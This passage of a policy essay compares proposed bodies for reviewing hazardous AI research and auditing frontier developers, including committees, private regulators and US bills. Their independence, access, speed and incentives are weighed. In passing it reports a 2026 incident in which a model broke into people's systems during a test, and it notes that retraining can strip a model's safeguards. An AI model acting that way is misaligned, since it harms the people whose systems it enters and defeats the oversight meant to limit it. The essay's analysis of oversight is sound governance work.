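Researchers responded most favorably to Stanford's panel, but it also asked the least of them. It delayed small grants by a week or two and let researchers suggest their own safeguards. Its reviewers were colleagues who would answer questions, while the conferences rely largely on anonymous strangers.

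The seven conditional acceptances at NeurIPS in 2020 suggest that late review can still change a paper when acceptance depends on it. The ICLR authors often went back on their concessions once reviewers could no longer affect the outcome, so power over publication seems to make authors comply without persuading many of them. The Stanford team with the chemical algorithm is the clearest case of researchers voluntarily returning to reviewers. They had a problem they could not solve alone, and they found it early enough to change the design.

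## How do the proposed AI review bodies measure up?

Stanford's panel and the conference committees were not created mainly for research that could cause serious harm. Four designs from 2025 and 2026 give that danger more attention. One covers individual pieces of research, and the other three cover AI models or the companies that build them.

### The four designs

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code of conduct for alignment research. The code expects researchers to release their data, code and models, with an exception for information hazards. Researchers who want to use the exception would convene a committee of at least three people: the principal investigator, who leads the study, a safety reviewer with no connection to it, and an outside expert in the relevant field. The committee would complete and sign a template with five parts:

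1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
2. How plausible the misuse is, and how much harm it would do.
3. Whether cuts or controlled access would reduce the danger.
4. How much to release, on a four-level scale: everything, a redacted version, access for vetted people only, or release at a later date.
5. A date or condition for looking at the decision again.

A missing part is reason enough to refuse the restriction. A public log would record the level chosen, the kinds of material withheld, the review date and the members' names. Others could then challenge the restriction, the choice of members, or a restriction that outlasts its review date. A second committee, with at least half its members new to the case, would hear the challenge. Research that a company uses to justify deploying a model would go to a standing committee that, like an IRB, keeps minutes.

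Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, propose a permanent board to keep the standards for AI audits up to date. They want auditors to follow a model from data collection through training to public use, and to examine the company's safety culture. The board would tell auditors how to conduct these audits, much as accounting boards write rules that others apply. It is unclear whether the board could halt a model's development or release. Manheim and colleagues argue that audits should provide information and leave requirements to lawmakers, but they also want standard setters to define tests that a model must pass before either can continue.

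*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license several competing private regulators. An AI developer that chose to join one and met its standards would get a certificate and protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models. The regulator would audit the developer once a year and could withdraw the certificate. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers, or harm from a company's own use of a model. People could therefore still sue a lab whose model broke into their systems during a test, as happened in 2026.

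The fourth design is government review. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally.
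- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

MONITOR and FRONTIER resemble Ball's design in part, because they would leave the testing to independent verification organizations. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to reviewing research, because it would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

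### Who chooses and pays the reviewers?

In Navaie's design, the principal investigator helps judge their own request, and the procedure doesn't specify who picks the other members. An investigator who wanted to hide an embarrassing result could call it a hazard and choose two friends as the other members. The main protection is that members must put their names to the decision and outsiders can contest their independence. This is a reasonable defense against unjustified secrecy but not against unjustified publication, because researchers who want to publish everything have no reason to convene a committee.

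Ball lets developers choose their regulator, the feature that did the most damage in credit ratings. To discourage developers from all choosing the most lenient one, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent regulator's license, and all of its clients would lose their legal protection at once. Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument. It would give a careful company a reason to avoid a lax regulator, but it would also give the commission a reason to hesitate. If half the industry used the same regulator, revoking its license would strip protection from many companies that had done nothing wrong.

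Ball also expects some of the regulators' staff to come from the AI industry, and suggests making these hires sell their shares, limiting the proportion of staff they make up, and keeping people with recent industry jobs off the regulators' boards.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make stricter recommendations, which would suit any design that relies on outside auditors. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry in either direction, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. They also call for an urgent search for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, which suggests they think no one has found a good one yet. Several of the authors work for organizations that evaluate AI and could gain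 from more auditing, though the rules would bind those organizations too.

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit to check the auditors, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, with the government giving final approval to its standards. This would protect the nonprofit from the labs, but it would then need protection from the government. The SEC, for example, made deep cuts to the original board's budget in 2026.

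Manheim and colleagues warn repeatedly about capture by industry, but they leave the board's funding and governance to a coalition of AI companies, auditors, regulators and international agencies. Nobody can judge the board's independence until that coalition decides who pays for it.

Government evaluators would not need the industry's money, but companies can still influence the law that creates the evaluators' jobs. In October 2026 *Politico* published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Companies lobby on most bills that affect them, and Congress had not adopted the draft. But if one lab's text became law, researchers at its rivals would have good reason to doubt the regulator.

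Reviewers can also have ties to a company's funders without having any to the company. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported in September that the United Nations' AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies the panel had assessed. Ahmed also reported that the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest after the investigation.

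A tie to a donor is weaker evidence of bias than a salary from a lab, since the donor may have no influence over what a panel member concludes. But researchers who learn about such a tie from a journalist will probably trust the panel less than if the UN had announced it when the members were appointed. The rules in the four designs would probably miss this kind of conflict. Ball's rule on selling shares covers what staff own, and Navaie's safety reviewer only has to be unconnected with the study. The disclosure rule that Brundage and colleagues recommend could cover it if "financial relationships" included grants to a reviewer's employer and the sources of those grants.

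### What could the reviewers find out?

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, according to how much an auditor has to take on trust. The first is about the best that outside assessors of AI manage today, and they still depend heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors get more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. Only at the fourth could they rule out serious deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, so for now all of these designs depend on the candor of the people under review.

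Under the proposal, auditors' access would include a model's internal workings, training processes, records of how the company uses its computers, and interviews with staff. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive files at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement.

Of the four designs, the SAFE AI Act would probably let reviewers see the most, because evaluators who work inside a company can see the test systems for themselves. But the government would have to compete with the labs to recruit them. Brundage and colleagues prefer not to rely entirely on governments for technical skill and speed. Ball expects private regulators to have more specialized expertise than a government agency, but he sets few rules for how they should work, so some could be excellent and others poor.

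Navaie's committee sees what the investigator chooses to show it. It would normally include someone who knows the experiment and someone who knows the field where harm could occur, which is more than the Minnesota board had for the Linux study. It need not include anyone who knows computer security or research ethics. When the relevant knowledge is proprietary, a company's own safety team can replace the outside expert, though claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk would still need a named external reviewer.

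Manheim and colleagues would make auditors report a safety failure even if the company fixed it before release. They argue that a company has already failed if it brings an unsafe system to an audit and expects the auditors to find the problems. The nuclear industry's inspectors, by contrast, keep such findings confidential to encourage frankness. To discourage concealment, Manheim and colleagues would treat a company with no internally reported failures as suspicious, but this is only a partial answer, because a company could report ten trivial problems and hide the serious one. Companies would probably disclose more if their reports to the auditors were confidential and only the totals were published.

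A better proposal is to publish auditors' confidentiality agreements, so that readers of an audit would know what kinds of information the auditors were not allowed to disclose.

### Representation and track record

Manheim and colleagues make the strongest case for representation. They want developers, auditors, regulators and the public, including people harmed by AI systems, to take part continuously. But they do not propose a number of seats or a voting rule, and the Forest Stewardship Council's history suggests that whether participants stay depends on those details.

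Navaie's proposed committee would give researchers more say than an IRB does, because the investigator sits on it. People who might be harmed by misuse of the research have no seat. They could contest a restriction if they heard about it, but that would be of little use to anyone who thinks the committee released too much.

Ball would put some people from outside government, such as academics, on the licensing commission, but the private regulators would not have to include anyone in particular. Under the congressional bills, the public would influence the regulator mainly through elected officials, and a regulator that answers to them could change direction after an election.

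None of the four designs has a track record. The closest thing to a trial is Navaie's test of a scoring system for the wider code, in which eight well-known alignment papers were scored on practices such as transparency and independent checking. A second person scored three of the papers, and the two sets of scores agreed fairly well (weighted kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests that people can apply the scoring system consistently, but nobody has tested whether a committee would make good decisions about information hazards.

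Most of Navaie's committees would also dissolve after a single case, so a researcher could not predict from one ruling how the next committee would rule. The public log could partly make up for this, especially if committees at different universities shared it.

Ball suggests that lawmakers could eventually judge private regulators by results, such as the number of injuries or cases of property damage involving the companies they cover. That could work for common harms such as fraud, but catastrophes are too rare for such a count to distinguish lax regulators from strict ones.

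### One paper under all four designs

Suppose a four-person university group is looking for a cheaper way to train models to read scientific papers. It spends $800 on rented computing time to try its method on an open-weight model, and finds that the model has also become much better at answering hazardous biology questions. A conference deadline is six weeks away. The group could publish a warning, the method, the improved model, or all three.

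| Design | Who decides about the paper | How fast | What the public sees | How the group can appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navaie's committee | The lead researcher and at least two others | No deadline | A log entry, with the members' names | To a committee that is at least half new |
| Audit standards board | The group itself | No review to wait for | Whatever the group publishes; perhaps a new audit standard later | No ruling to appeal |
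| Licensed private regulators | The group itself | No review; the model's developer has a yearly audit if it has joined | Whatever the group publishes | No ruling to appeal |
| Congressional bills | Probably the group itself, unless the government acts against the model | Emergency orders almost at once under the SAFE AI Act; most other measures after 18 months | Whatever the group publishes, and any order against the model | Probably in court |

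Even Navaie's committee would meet only if the group thought of withholding something. The code also covers alignment research, so people working on cheaper training may not think it applies to them. If their funder required it anyway, the committee might decide to publish the warning, share the method with a few vetted researchers who could confirm the result, and keep the improved model private. A log entry as vague as "training method, biology" could still give an attacker a lead.

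An audit standards board would not rule on the paper, but it could use the finding. Manheim and colleagues point out that further training can undo a model's safety training, so auditors may need to test how a model behaves without those safeguards if users will be able to retrain it. The board could ask auditors of open-weight models to try the paper's method. It would have to send them the instructions confidentially, because publishing the test would also show others how to remove the safeguards.

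Under Ball's system, no private regulator would have a reason to read the group's paper, because the group is not a company that needs protection from lawsuits. The developer of the original model might have joined such a regulator. Ball imagines separate regulators with standards suited to open-weight models, but acknowledges that anyone with a model's weights can often remove its safeguards cheaply and that the solution is unclear. The developer could make its next model harder to retrain, but that would not change the copies people already had.

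The bills in Congress are mainly about AI developers. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, set requirements by developer size and concentrated on the largest. A group that spends $800 would almost certainly fall outside that version. The US life sciences policy of the same month would probably not cover the group's work either, because it exempts most purely computational work.

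A conference reviewer might still flag a hazardous result, but by then the group may have posted it online. This gap in review matters because small groups can now produce such results and academic researchers are the most likely to publish a method in full.

### Could companies ignore a voluntary body?

Navaie accepts that a lab that adopts the code alone takes on burdens its competitors avoid, and proposes that outsiders change the incentives, beginning with conferences and funders. A conference could refuse papers about safety that lack the required documents, so that everyone who wanted to publish there would carry the same burden. A funder could make review a condition of its grants, as Stanford does. Navaie also wants funders to spend 5–10% of their safety research budgets on teams that try to refute important safety claims.

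These levers would work on the hypothetical university group, which needs grants and publications. They would work less well on a company that funds its own research and keeps the results private. They could also hurt small groups most, since paperwork that takes a large lab's staff an afternoon might take a doctoral student a week. Navaie proposes giving such groups free computing time and practical help, which would need funding.

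Insurers have more influence over companies. An insurer that might have to pay for a disaster can demand an audit before it sells a policy, much as the nuclear industry's insurer uses inspection reports. Some insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, according to Brundage and colleagues, who want governments to settle those requests quickly and to buy AI only from frontier companies with explicit coverage for AI-related risks. Governments could also require an audit in their purchasing contracts.

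This approach conflicts with Ball's, which would attract companies by protecting them from lawsuits over misuse. Insurers have influence because companies fear those lawsuits. A company with full protection would need less insurance, and its insurer would have less reason to ask how easily people could misuse the company's models. One of Ball's alternatives would reduce the conflict by limiting the protection to smaller harms, such as incidents with less than $500 million in property damage. Companies would then still need insurance against the catastrophes that matter most here.

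Computing providers could refuse to rent chips for an experiment that had not passed review. That might work for the largest training runs, which need thousands of chips and are hard to hide. It would not have caught the university group, whose $800 order would have looked like any other. Some people have proposed building monitoring into the chips, but Ball objects that this would create a security weakness in all of them and might let the government spy on their users. People can also run capable models on their own hardware. Providers would therefore be a useful check mainly on a few big companies.

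Review is already becoming less voluntary for the biggest developers. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has given them until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. In September, Schiff praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and argued that Congress should require all of them to do this (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Such a law would still not guarantee that the people under review are candid.

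### Would review be too slow?

Manheim and colleagues show how quickly audit standards can become outdated. In less than a year, ChatGPT went through several underlying models and gained the ability to handle images, so a standard written for the first version would have missed much of what later ones could do. They recommend combining broad principles with detailed rules that the board can change quickly. Unlike a fixed list of tests, a principle such as "test what a determined user could make the model do" would cover the university group's method as soon as anyone knew about it.

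Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They would attach conditions to each conclusion and withdraw it automatically once those conditions no longer held. A new model or a serious incident would trigger another review. Ball's yearly audit is therefore too slow on its own, though a private regulator could choose to do more. The 18-month wait in the SAFE AI Act is the most serious delay, because the evaluators could end up facing systems that nobody had in mind when Congress wrote the law.

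Reviewing a single paper doesn't have to take long. Stanford's panel usually finishes its exchange with researchers in a week or two, whereas the 90-day target in US pathogen review would make the university group miss its conference. Navaie's procedure could have a deadline of ten working days without much difficulty if universities kept a list of experts who had agreed to serve.

Deciding what happens when a committee misses its deadline is harder. If the researchers can then publish everything, an overworked committee endangers the public, but if they must keep waiting, reviewers can block a paper by doing nothing. One compromise is to let the researchers publish everything except the disputed part and give the committee a single extension, which it must justify in writing.

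Deadlines will not help with research that AI systems carry out themselves, because a team of agents can run more experiments overnight than a committee could read about in a year. Reviewers would have to approve limits in advance, such as which subjects the agents may work on, how much computing power they may use and whether they can access the internet. Someone would then need to check that the limits were working, since a misconfigured connection was enough to cause the 2026 incidents.

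### Will someone else discover it anyway?

If another group is about to publish the same method, the group that withholds it may lose the credit without protecting anyone. Suppose five other groups are working on similar problems, and each has an independent 10% chance of finding the method in any given month. The chance that none of them has found it is about 59% (0.9⁵) after one month and about 4% (0.9³⁰) after six. On average, the secret would last between two and three months.

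General progress also makes secrets less valuable. Ball estimated in 2025 that better algorithms and cheaper computing cut the cost of a given AI capability to about a tenth within roughly a year. Even if nobody rediscovered the shortcut, more people could soon afford the same result without it.

These are good arguments against permanent secrecy, but a delay of two or three months can be worthwhile if somebody uses the time. The developer could change a model it was about to release, and companies that make DNA to order could tighten their checks on customers. If nobody has a plan for the delay, the case for withholding is much weaker. Navaie's template covers when the committee will reconsider, and would be better if it also covered what people would do in the meantime.

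Rediscovery by another research group is also less dangerous than publication. The second group might notice the hazard and keep quiet too, and many would-be attackers who could run published code lack the skill to work out the method themselves. A committee could therefore release the warning and hold back the code, accepting that experts will soon work out the rest.

A tool in Navaie's proposed code could help the doctoral student who obeyed the committee and watched a rival publish first, although the code uses it for a different purpose. Researchers would publish a hash of each important file. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file but reveals almost nothing about its contents. A student who had published a dated hash of the withheld paper could later release the paper and prove that it existed before the rival's. Conferences would have to agree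 to recognize such claims, but that would be a small burden and would remove one reason for hiding a dangerous result from reviewers.
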